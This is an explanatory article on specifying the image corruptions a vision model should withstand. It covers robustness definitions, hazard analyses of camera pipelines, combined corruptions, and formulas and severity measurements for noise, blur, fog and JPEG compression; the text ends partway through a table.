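# Specifying the image corruptions a vision model should withstand

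## What image corruptions are and how robustness to them is defined

An image corruption degrades an image without changing the correct output for it. Examples include sensor noise in a dark room, rain on a lens and blocky patches in an over-compressed file. Unlike the deliberate manipulations that security researchers study, corruptions are not chosen to cause mistakes. A vision model that labels a clean photograph correctly will often mislabel a corrupted copy, and an engineer who wants to prevent this must first decide which corruptions the model has to withstand.

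Three copies of a photograph show a car by the side of a road. One has a small random value added to every pixel, which imitates a camera sensor in low light. Another has synthetic fog laid over it. The third was saved as a JPEG, a file format that discards detail to save space, at such a low quality that the picture breaks up into visible squares. Most people will still see a car in all three.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. The researchers graded the damage to the images from 0, no visible loss, to 1, where none of the original's visual information survives. People's accuracy held until the damage reached 0.91 for noise, 0.94 for JPEG compression and 0.84 for frost, the closest corruption tested to fog, which the experiment left out.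 ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, missed the car in three of the paper's eight sample pictures, all of which people recognised easily.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the work on corruptions uses two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and its validation set, which researchers use for testing, has 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and much smaller images, so experiments on it need little compute. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label is wrong. A clean image is the original dataset image, before any corruption is applied, though it may already have flaws from the camera or file compression.

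A corruption function is a program that takes a clean image and some parameters and returns an image with a given type of corruption, such as fog. Severity is the strength of the corruption, often given as a level from 1 to 5. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that level 3 can mean very different amounts of damage for two corruption types in the same benchmark. They also compare two functions, both called "Gaussian blur", whose five levels do not match.

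The condition that the correct answer stays the same may also not hold at high severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the top severity level of the standard corruptions because the damage often hides the object. If nobody could identify a car from the damaged picture, it makes little sense to count the model's answer as a mistake just because the dataset label is still "car".

Short of that point, corruptions produce covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes while the relation between an image and its label stays the same. Images from outside a model's training distribution are called out-of-distribution data, so whether a foggy photograph counts depends on the model's training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and compression used in the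 usual tests. The images in those tests are out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet, but fairly ordinary for one trained on images from the web.

The definition also should not assume that people cope with corruptions and models do not. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on 14 corruptions and found no model that matched human accuracy over the whole range from slight to total damage. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory on six deliberately artificial distortions and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers, even though these observers had 2.5 seconds per image rather than a fifth of a second. The two studies used distortions and models too different for either result to refute the other. The definition relies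 on people to judge whether the answer can still be seen in the image, and it can do so even if models overtake them.

### Robustness as an average

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition of corruption robustness that the field still uses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

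The original paper misplaces one bracket in the formula; *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) prints it correctly. The inner probability is the accuracy of the classifier *f* under a single corruption *c*. It is the chance that *f* returns the correct label *y* after *c* is applied to a clean image *x*, where *x* and *y* are drawn together from the distribution D. The outer expectation averages these accuracies over C, the set of corruption functions, weighting each by P_C(c), which should approximate how often that corruption occurs in the real world. Fog at severity 2 and fog at severity 4 count as two members of C.

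A model's corruption robustness can depend heavily on the weight given to each corruption type. Suppose a model labels 70% of noisy images correctly, 40% of foggy ones and 80% of heavily compressed ones (invented figures). For an indoor camera whose degraded images are half noisy and half compressed, the model's corruption robustness is 75%. For a harbour camera whose degraded images are 50% foggy, 20% noisy and 30% compressed, it is 58%. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published with the definition, weights its 15 corruption types equally by convention, not based on an estimate of how often each occurs. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can choose other weights to suit the application, and mention heavy snow for systems in the Arctic.

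Because the score is an average, a model can score highly and still be useless in one condition. If dense fog makes up 5% of the weight, a classifier that fails on every foggy image can still reach 95%. The score is also an accuracy, so a model can raise it just by getting better on images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this when they compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet, a much older network. ResNet-50 has a top-1 error of 23.9% on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and it also makes fewer errors on corrupted images. But it loses slightly more accuracy between clean and corrupted images, at 105 on a scale that sets AlexNet's loss at 100. Readers of a robustness figure therefore need the clean accuracy as well.

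### Robustness in the worst case

A large part of the robustness literature deals with a different quantity: the worst that an attacker can do with a very small change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the corresponding training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

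Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. For each image, the attacker looks for the δ in S that gives the highest loss. Training then adjusts θ to make that loss small. S is usually a small ball under some norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains the most common choice, an ℓ∞ bound of ε, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. With ε at 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Norm-bounded adversarial robustness is a model's performance against the worst change inside such a ball.

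Hendrycks and Dietterich give a slightly different formula for the worst case, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, it uses a single δ for all images. Mądry et al. and Carlini et al. let the attacker choose δ separately for each image, which is harder on the model.

Averages and worst cases also need different tests. A few hundred or a few thousand random draws will estimate an average well enough, but they are unlikely to find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. However, a model that withstands every change in the ball may still fail in fog, because fog changes many pixels by much more than ε. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but defend work on it because the set is well defined and because a model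 that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### What anyone can write down

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, use a term that covers fog and attackers alike. The perturbation set S(x) of an image *x* is the set of all altered versions that the model should treat as equivalent to *x*. For the norm-bounded attacker it takes one line:

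$$S(x)=\{x+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}$$

The norm *p* and the radius ε fully specify the set S(x). A program can test whether any picture belongs to it by subtracting the original and comparing the size of the difference with ε. It can also generate as many members as needed.

The phrase "every corruption a camera may produce" makes sense in English, but no program can test a picture against it or draw a sample from it. Wong and Kolter write that real-world changes can be "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations", but corruptions can still be treated mathematically to some extent.

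**A single corruption can be formalised** as the set S(x) = {T(x, r) : r ∈ R}, where T is the corruption function and R is the range of parameters in which the model has to cope. Hu and colleagues turned frost into such a requirement by specifying that a model's accuracy on frosted images must not fall below its accuracy on the originals as long as the damage stays within 0.84 on their scale. The set is defined as exactly as the norm ball, although the function may well be a poor imitation of real frost.

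A chosen list of corruptions can also be defined formally, as the union of the sets for each corruption. ImageNet-C is such a list, with 15 corruption types at five severities, and applying it to all 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million images. Defining a list exactly does not show that it was well chosen. Hu and colleagues started with 50 transformations from two software collections and ended with eight. They dropped some as unrelated to safety and others because they could not be varied smoothly, then kept one transformation for each hazard.

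The complete set S(x) can be defined in principle, but the definition is hard to apply. A digital picture of a given size has finitely many possible pixel values, so the set of all possible pictures is finite, and S(x) could be defined as those pictures in which a person would still see the car. However, somebody would have to look at every candidate, and the definition gives no method for producing candidates. The title of the paper by Hu and colleagues is roughly this rule, and to make it checkable they had to measure a tolerable range for each transformation separately. The set also changes, because new camera software and photo filters create corruptions that did not exist when the list was written. Wang and colleagues say outright that the standard benchmark corruptions do not completely cover real-world variation.

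### Coverage, and why training needs a specification

Coverage is the extent to which a system's test or training corruptions include those it will meet in use. Shen and colleagues measured a narrower version of this within individual corruption types. They divided a 0-to-1 scale of visual damage into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if at least 20 test images fell into it. Across the nine ImageNet-C corruption types they checked, coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. ImageNet-C has hardly any images with mild Gaussian noise, and including the missing half of the scale reverses the ranking of two networks in the study.

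A percentage like this can be calculated only if the whole is known. For motion blur, the whole is the range from no damage to total damage. No one knows the full set of corruption types, so the fraction covered by ImageNet-C's 15 types can't be calculated.

Training has the same limit. The standard tool is augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by cropping or mirroring them, to teach the model to ignore such changes. To augment with fog, someone has to either write a function that simulates it or photograph real fog. Wong and Kolter take a version of the second approach and learn a perturbation set from pairs of clean and altered images, but the pairs contain only the changes that the collectors happened to capture. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, someone must specify S before the search for the most harmful δ in S can start, and the resulting guarantee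 covers only the changes in S.

Images from the web include blurred and over-compressed pictures that nobody specified, but they are still only a sample of possible corruptions, and nobody has listed which ones they contain. Li and colleagues found that current models average around 60% or better on ImageNet-C and do much worse on six distortions designed to be rare online. The ImageNet-C result may reflect robustness or earlier training on similar damage, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

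Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark because researchers who did so would overestimate how robust their models are. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still follows this rule. It reports results on eight robustness datasets, including ImageNet-C, and uses them only for testing.

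## Listing the corruptions a system may meet, and why the list stays incomplete

The usual way to list corruptions is to follow an image from the scene to the model and ask at each step what could damage it. For example, one could follow a car's front-camera image of a cyclist at a junction.

### From the scene to the model

Fog, rain or snow may hide part of the cyclist before light reaches the camera. Daylight changes the brightness of the picture, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast depends on both the lighting and the object's colour.

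Dirt, water drops and ice on the lens cover parts of the picture, and condensation adds halos when the air outside suddenly cools. *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Secci and Ceccarelli, 2020) also mentions gravel from other cars' tyres, which can scratch or crack the glass, and flare, a row of coloured spots that appears when sunlight reflects inside the lens. If the lens focuses at the wrong distance, the cyclist is blurred. If the car or the cyclist moves while the shutter is open, the blur runs in the direction of the movement.

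The sensor behind the lens turns light into electrical charge and then into numbers. In low light these numbers fluctuate at random, partly because light arrives in separate particles. Sensor cells can fail and leave black dots, and dust on the sensor casts small round shadows. Each cell measures only brightness, so the picture would be grey without the Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters laid over the cells.

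A chip called the image signal processor then works out the full colour of every pixel from the mosaic, removes noise, sharpens edges and corrects lens distortions. Each step can fail separately. If the colour step fails, the picture looks coarse and greenish, because the mosaic has twice as many green filters as red or blue ones. Even when the chip works as intended, noise removal may smooth away fine detail.

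Most cameras then compress the picture, and JPEG leaves visible squares at low quality. Video compression stores mostly the changes from one frame to the next, so a data packet lost in transmission can smear the picture until the next complete frame arrives. Faults in storage or transmission can also flip bits. Hendrycks and Dietterich list these bit errors as a cause of impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image. Finally, a program resizes the picture to fit the model's input. Enlarging a small picture makes its pixels visible as blocks, and shrinking a large one carelessly produces jagged edges and patterns that were not in the scene.

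Becker and colleagues group these steps into four stages and classify each corruption by its cause as well as its appearance. Bad focus, movement and the camera's own smoothing all produce what people call blur, but a model that handles one may fail on another. A list based on appearance alone would have a single entry for all three.

### Crossing guide words with parts of the vision process

A walk like this finds only the corruptions its author thinks of. The chemical industry uses a procedure called HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) to prompt experts to consider deviations they would otherwise miss. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied it to computer vision.

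They began with a model in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes objects and reaches a camera, which passes data to an algorithm. They divided this route into seven "locations": light sources, the medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. For each location they chose parameters that describe its state. The medium has five, including its transparency and the particles in it, and the seven locations together have 52.

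The team then chose 17 guide words, short expressions for ways a parameter can deviate from what the designer expects. Every HAZOP includes seven of them, such as "more", "less" and "part of". The other ten, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower", deal with space and time.

The experts went through every pairing of a parameter with a guide word and wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and whether that would harm the result. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means that a lamp shines more strongly than expected and overexposes the objects under it. "As well as" applied to the lens aperture led the experts to a less obvious hazard, which is that reflections inside the lens can project the aperture's outline onto the picture, and the algorithm may take it for an object.

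Pairing 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and the team ended up with 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write in the magazine ERCIM News that the work took nine experts a year.

To check that the entries describe real difficulties, the team marked the areas of test pictures that contained a hazard and ran six stereo matching programs, which estimate distance from a pair of pictures. On three datasets, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole picture. However, many of the entries are not corruptions. A wall without texture or a row of identical objects makes stereo matching hard without degrading the image. Someone who uses the list for a corruption specification has to separate such entries from the actual corruptions.

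Zendel and colleagues say that the list is "not considered final" and that they want to add lessons from tests and from systems in use. Zendel et al. (2017) followed up in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* by listing stereo test cases still missing from existing datasets. By the time of Zendel's (2023) dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist had more than 1,000 entries.

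### Taking the camera apart

Secci and Ceccarelli used a different safety engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers take each component of a device and work out how it can fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. They divided a vehicle camera into lens, body, Bayer filter, sensor and image signal processor, analyzed each one, and then searched the literature for failures they had missed.

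Their list has 26 headings. Fourteen concern the lens, six the image signal processor, four the sensor, one the camera body and one the Bayer filter. Seven of the lens problems can also affect the body. The headings do not correspond to 26 distinct changes to an image, because a camera damaged by heat or salt water may produce almost any of the other effects, and one that lets in water will probably stop sending pictures.

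The method normally goes on to rank the failures by probability and seriousness. Secci and Ceccarelli could not do this because they had no reference data for the ratings. Instead, they ran simulations in which a trained driving program steered a virtual car while they altered each camera frame. They simulated 14 kinds of failure in 31 versions and left out the rest, either because the effect on the image was unclear or because they considered the failure very rare. The program attempted 150 drives with each version and 150 with clean images. It had four collisions when the images were clean. When they were blurred, it collided in 47% of the drives in sunshine and 63% in cloudy, wet weather, even though its training had included blurred images.

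The analysis covers only the camera, so its list leaves out fog in the street and packets lost on the way to another computer. CV-HAZOP covers more of the process but in less detail for any particular camera, so it makes sense to use both.

### Why the list stays open

Neither method can produce a complete list of image changes. An entry such as "motion blur" covers a continuous range of lengths and directions. Zendel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images even at the small size of 640 by 480 pixels. They therefore recommend testing one representative of each class of similar images, but admit that the classes are hard to define.

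Many corruptions also depend on information that the pixels do not contain. Defocus blur depends on distance, and motion blur depends on how the camera and objects move during the exposure. Photographs of a street and of a flat poster of that street could have identical pixels, but bad focus would blur near and far objects differently in the street and evenly on the poster. To describe defocus blur in the previous section's notation, S(x) = {T(x, r) : r ∈ R}, *r* would have to include the distance of every point, which an ordinary photo does not record. Secci and Ceccarelli left flare out of their simulations partly because it depends on the sun's position and the car's movement.

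New equipment brings new corruptions, just as new photo filters do. Secci and Ceccarelli's list of failures includes bright lines across the picture caused by lidar, a laser instrument that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. Its beam can permanently damage a camera's sensor. A list for road cameras written before cars carried lasers would not have included this failure.

An incomplete list might be enough if its author had data on how often corruptions really occur and could show that the missing ones were too rare to matter. But Secci and Ceccarelli had no such data, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduces a test for models that take both images and text, states that its results should not be read as estimates of how often failures occur naturally.

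The boundary between a corruption and a change of content is also disputed. *SwordBench* defines it by severity, but it also depends on the task. A failed Bayer filter turns the picture grey, which hardly affects a program that detects cyclists but removes most of the information needed to read traffic lights.

### Counting the combinations

A camera can photograph a foggy street in low light through a dirty lens, so corruptions also have to be listed in combination. With ImageNet-C's 15 types at five severities, the number of ways to apply *k* different types one after another is

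$$N_k=\frac{15!}{(15-k)!}\cdot 5^k$$

With 15 corruption types at five severity levels each, there are 15 × 5 = 75 single corruptions, 15 × 14 × 5² = 5,250 ordered pairs of different types, and 15 × 14 × 13 × 5³ = 341,250 ordered triples. Applying every triple to all 50,000 validation images would produce about 17 billion images, compared with 3.75 million for the single corruptions.

The order of corruptions changes the result. JPEG compression applied after noise discards some of the grain and turns part of the rest into blocks, whereas noise added after compression stays intact on top of the blocks. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the benchmark's single noise corruptions are noise followed by compression.

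Physics usually fixes the order of corruptions, since fog comes before sensor noise and sensor noise before compression. Allowing only one order for each group of corruptions reduces the figures to 2,625 pairs and 56,875 triples. These are still large numbers, and they hold only if the picture goes through the process once. A phone may compress a photo, an app may then change its colours, and a messaging service may shrink and compress it again. Even the larger count leaves out sequences that repeat a corruption type.

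### Does robustness to single corruptions carry over?

Nobody would need to test thousands of pairs if single corruptions predicted what combinations do. The simplest prediction is that the losses add up. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measures how far this is wrong with an interaction term, which for two corruptions *a* and *b* is

$$\Delta_{\text{int}}=A_{\text{joint}}-(A_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_a-\Delta_b)$$

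where the *A* terms are accuracies and Δ_a is the accuracy lost to *a* alone. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images, and fog costs it 20 points and noise 10 (invented figures). The sum predicts 60%. If the model scores only 45% with both, the term is −15, which means that the corruptions make each other worse.

*Modality Fault Lines* reports the opposite pattern for models that take text, images and sound, where joint corruption did less harm than the sum of the separate harms. That is weak evidence about fog and noise in one picture, because the experiment corrupted different kinds of input together. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so if two corruptions each take 50 points off an accuracy of 90, their joint harm has to be less than the sum.

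The same effect appears in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images. One of them, OpenVLA, faced changed lighting and a changed camera view at the same time. By the study's estimates, correcting only the lighting reduced the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting only the view reduced it by 0.19, and correcting both reduced it by 0.86. The changed view alone therefore added 0.82 to the risk, and the changed lighting alone added 0.67. Testing each change separately would have shown that the robot was likely to fail, but not that correcting only one of the two achieves very little. For another model, π0.5, the effects mostly added up, so the result for one model is weak evidence about another.

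Secci and Ceccarelli's simulations show that a corruption can be much more dangerous in one kind of weather than in another. When they made the images 2.5 times brighter, the driving program collided in 69% of its drives in sunshine but in at most a third in cloud or rain, where the images were already dark. One of their two ice patterns caused three collisions in sunshine and 22 in cloud and rain.

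In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on single corruptions prepares image classifiers for combinations. They trained the classifiers on clean pictures and six single corruptions, then tested them on 160 ordered combinations of two to six. Encouraging a network to represent every corrupted version of a picture in the same way helped only slightly. A network's accuracy on the combinations did not correlate with how similarly it represented the single corruptions, although many robustness methods rely on this similarity.

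Networks with a separate module to undo each corruption did consistently better in the same experiment. But the researchers switched on the right modules for each test picture, and when a camera is in use, nobody has already identified the corruptions in each picture. Their corruptions were also rather artificial, including inverted colours and a 90-degree rotation.

*SpaceDG* (2026) is closer to ordinary photography, and its results are more encouraging. It tests how well models reason about the positions of objects in degraded images, and includes six realistic mixtures such as night capture, a wet lens with motion, and a compressed portrait. Each mixture has one main degradation at its usual strength and others at milder levels. A base model averaged 37.0 on the mixtures before training on SpaceDG's degraded images, and scored higher afterward. The gains were especially large for haze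 at long range, compressed portraits, and motion combined with bad focus.

The two studies differ in task and models, but their different mixtures probably explain part of the disagreement. A picture with one strong corruption and some mild ones is still fairly close to the single-corruption pictures in training, unlike one with six strong corruptions. Single-corruption training therefore seems worth doing for mild mixtures. A system should still be tested on the combinations it is likely to meet, which many benchmarks omit. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* lists mixed distortions and compression chains among its own test's omissions.

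### The case for a complete list

Much of this argument assumes a camera that could end up anywhere, but some cameras stay in one place, such as above a conveyor belt in a factory. There, the lamps never change, the parts pass at a constant distance and speed, and a short cable connects the camera to its computer. Snow and unfamiliar codecs are irrelevant, and the engineer knows in advance the distance and motion that a photograph normally doesn't record. It seems the engineer could list every corruption that matters.

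CV-HAZOP offers some support. When Zendel and colleagues applied it to stereo matching in rooms and on roads, six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They struck out 552 as not applicable, kept 289, and could not decide on 106 from the existing test data. Their list still included snow, fog and rain, so a factory's list would probably be shorter.

But the list is complete only as long as the factory stays as described. Dust settles on the lens, a lamp ages, sensor cells die, and a technician replaces the camera with a newer model whose software sharpens the picture differently. Someone has to keep checking that the conditions still hold. The remaining entries also have continuous ranges and can combine. Even a short list may include corruptions that nobody has tested. KITTI, a set of road pictures, contained more of the hazards than the other two datasets in the study, but only 76 of the 289.

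The other argument for completeness relies on simulators. A program that models light, air, objects and a camera does not need a separate entry for every combination. Its user sets the density of the fog, the height of the sun and the speed of the car, and the program calculates their joint effect in the right physical order. It also records the distance to every point in the scene. AIT (2014), the Austrian research institute behind CV-HAZOP, presented a tool chain that generates test images with this depth information. Simulation therefore answers the objection about missing depth and motion, and it removes most of the impossible combinations.

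A simulator does not make the list complete, because it produces only the effects that somebody has programmed. Secci and Ceccarelli used one that could simulate rain and flare, but they had to change its code to add camera failures, and they pasted pictures of cracks, dirt and ice over the frames. Even a few parameters can also require many tests. Ten parameters with five settings each give 9,765,625 combinations, and the user cannot learn from the simulator which of them occur on real roads.

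Physical tests can help with that, but they are expensive. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic corruptions to decide which images to test physically first. It takes the images that a model classifies correctly when clean and ranks them by the average probability the model assigns to the right answer after corruption. How many of the failures this finds depends partly on which synthetic changes are used in the ranking.

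## Writing a corruption as a function and setting its required range

To test a model against a listed corruption such as "fog", we need a function that produces fog and a decision about how much of it the model must withstand. The functions for the most common corruptions are short. In the formulas below, *x* is the clean image, *y* is the corrupted image, and pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white unless stated otherwise.

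### Noise, blur, fog and compression as formulas

The number of photons, or particles of light, that a sensor cell catches varies by chance. A cell that catches 100 photons on average will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. A cell that catches 10,000 will typically be off by about 100. The noise therefore grows with the signal, though more slowly than the signal itself. The camera's electronics add some noise that doesn't depend on the light. A common approximation combines the two:

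$$y=x+n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\;ax+b)$$

Here *n* is a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *ax* + *b*. The fewer photons a white pixel represents, the larger *a* is, and *b* is the variance of the electronic noise. Setting *a* to 0 gives noise with the same variance at every pixel, which ImageNet-C calls Gaussian noise. Its "shot noise" corresponds to the photon term, *ax*. In the benchmark's code, a white pixel represents 60 photons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5.

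Blur spreads the light from each point over the neighbouring pixels. The operation is a convolution:

$$y(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}k(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v)$$

The kernel *k* is a small grid of weights that add up to 1. The weights form a line for motion blur, fill a disc for defocus, and fall off from the centre along a bell curve for Gaussian blur. If the camera moves sideways by five pixels during the exposure, *k* has five weights of 0.2 in a row, and a white line one pixel wide on a black background becomes a dark grey band five pixels wide. The formula applies one kernel to the whole picture, whereas real defocus blur varies with distance from the camera.

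Fog removes some of an object's light on the way to the camera and adds scattered daylight:

$$y(p)=t(p)\,x(p)+(1-t(p))\,A,\qquad t(p)=e^{-\beta d(p)}$$

For a pixel *p*, *d*(*p*) is the distance to the object, *A* is the colour of the haze, and β is the density of the fog. *t*(*p*) is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β at 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a cyclist 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from a cyclist 100 metres away does.

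ImageNet photographs have no distance data, so Hendrycks and Dietterich could not use this formula. Instead, they generated a random cloud pattern for each picture with the diamond-square algorithm, a computer graphics method, so the fog may be thicker over a nearby dog than over the hills behind it. Becker and colleagues contrast such functions with Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street pictures whose simulated fog depends on distance.

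JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat area to a fine checkerboard. The weights are called frequency coefficients. The program divides each coefficient *F* by a step size *Q* and keeps only the nearest whole number, from which the decoder recovers an approximate value:

$$\hat F(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

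With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 comes back as 32 and one of 7 comes back as 0. With a step of 80, both become 0. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are usually largest for the fine patterns, so fine detail is lost first. The program rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks no longer match at their edges and the familiar squares appear. The ImageNet-C code uses quality settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 out of 100.

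### Noise before and after the camera's processing

The noise formula describes the raw sensor signal, but most datasets contain photographs that the camera has already processed. Noise added after this processing looks different from noise that has gone through it.

One reason is the gamma curve, roughly *y* = *x*^(1/2.2), which brightens dark areas. Suppose that a white pixel stands for 1,000 photons, so that *a* is 0.001, and that the electronics add no noise. In the raw signal, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.022 in an area at half of full brightness and 0.003 in a dark area at 1%. The gamma curve is steeper near black, so it multiplies the noise by about 5.6 in the dark area and by about 0.66 in the brighter one. In the finished picture, the noise is about 0.018 in the dark area and 0.015 in the brighter one, which had seven times as much noise as the dark area before processing.

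Processing also changes the texture of the noise. The camera estimates missing colours from neighbouring cells, so an error in one cell spreads to the pixels around it. White balance multiplies the colour channels, including their noise, by different factors. Noise removal then smooths the fine grain and can leave soft, coloured blotches. By contrast, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise function draws a separate random number for each colour of every pixel. A model that learns to ignore this fine grain may still fail on the blotches.

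Blurring a finished picture also gives the wrong result where a light was too bright for the sensor to record. A car's headlight may be ten times as bright as the maximum the sensor can record. If the camera moves by five pixels during the exposure, each of those pixels receives twice the maximum, and the photograph shows a white streak. If a program blurs the finished picture instead, it spreads a recorded value of 1 over five pixels and produces a dull grey streak of 0.2.

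A specification for a particular camera should say where in the camera's processing each function acts. Developers who have raw files can add noise to them and then run the camera's own processing. Those with only finished pictures can approximately reverse the processing, add the noise and process the result again, but this can't recover values the sensor clipped.

### Measuring how strong a corruption is

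The usual measure of how far a corrupted picture is from its original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. On a scale from 0 to 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. A lower PSNR means more damage. For Gaussian noise, the MSE is simply the variance of the noise, as long as no pixel leaves the range from 0 to 1. A standard deviation of 0.08 gives an MSE of 0.0064 and a PSNR of 21.9 dB. A standard deviation of 0.38 gives an MSE of 0.1444 and 8.4 dB.

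These are the lowest and highest settings in the ImageNet-C code. Becker and colleagues measured the PSNR of all five on photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes:

| Severity | Standard deviation | Calculated PSNR (dB) | Measured PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

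The measured pictures are less damaged than the formula predicts, mainly because the code clips pixel values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. At severity 5, clipping changes about a fifth of mid-grey pixels and half of white ones, and removes roughly 40% of the squared error.

PSNR treats all pixel differences alike, so Becker and colleagues also used SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents the two pictures. They applied all three measures to every severity level of the corruption functions in three collections. These contain 19 functions from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 distortions from ARNIQA (a program that rates image quality), and 16 simulated faults of cameras and their electronics.

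Both ImageNet-C and ARNIQA have a function called "Gaussian blur". PSNR and LPIPS show how differently they use the five levels (higher LPIPS means more damage):

| Severity | ImageNet-C: PSNR | ARNIQA: PSNR | ImageNet-C: LPIPS | ARNIQA: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
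| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A value of 50 dB means no measurable change. Level 1 in ImageNet-C is about as strong as level 3 in ARNIQA, and level 2 is about as strong as level 4. So a requirement that a model withstand "Gaussian blur up to severity 3" could mean a mild blur or a strong one, depending on the scale.

Severity levels are also not comparable across corruption types. At severity 3, frost measures 9.7 dB and JPEG compression 26.7 dB, so the squared error from frost is fifty times larger. Sometimes a higher level does less damage than a lower one. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture, measures 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3.

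Some of the measurements are probably due to software faults. Five of the 24 ARNIQA functions, including impulse noise, had no measurable effect at any severity level. ARNIQA's JPEG function gave a PSNR of 0.5 dB at severity 5, which is close to the difference between a black image and a white one and far more damage than real JPEG compression does. The SSIM figures also look inconsistent between the collections. At severity 5 the two Gaussian blurs are close in PSNR and LPIPS, but the damage measured by SSIM is 0.03 for one and 0.39 for the other. The researchers may have scaled the images differently. It is worth measuring what a corruption function does before naming it in a requirement.

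None of the three measures shows how hard a picture is to recognise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does. But by PSNR at severity 5, brightness is the stronger corruption, at 9.4 dB against 11.8 for fog, because brightening changes nearly every pixel even if all the outlines survive. Becker and colleagues therefore present their measurements as descriptions of the damage, not predictions of a model's errors. The measurements also need a clean original, so they can't be used on a photograph taken in real fog.

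The team's software, imdeg, can use the measurements to put different functions on a common scale. A user first measures the damage a function does to a small set of pictures, and the program then picks the function's level that comes closest to the requested damage. It cannot go beyond the function's strongest level.

### Classifying corruptions by cause and effect

Becker and colleagues label each function with a cause and an effect. There are four causes, which are the stages of the imaging process described in the previous section, and eleven effects, such as noise, blur and occlusion. Most of the 44 possible pairings never arise, and the team settled on twelve groups:

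| Group | Main cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | sensor and optics | shot noise, bad pixels |
| Blur | sensor and optics | bad focus, motion, zoom |
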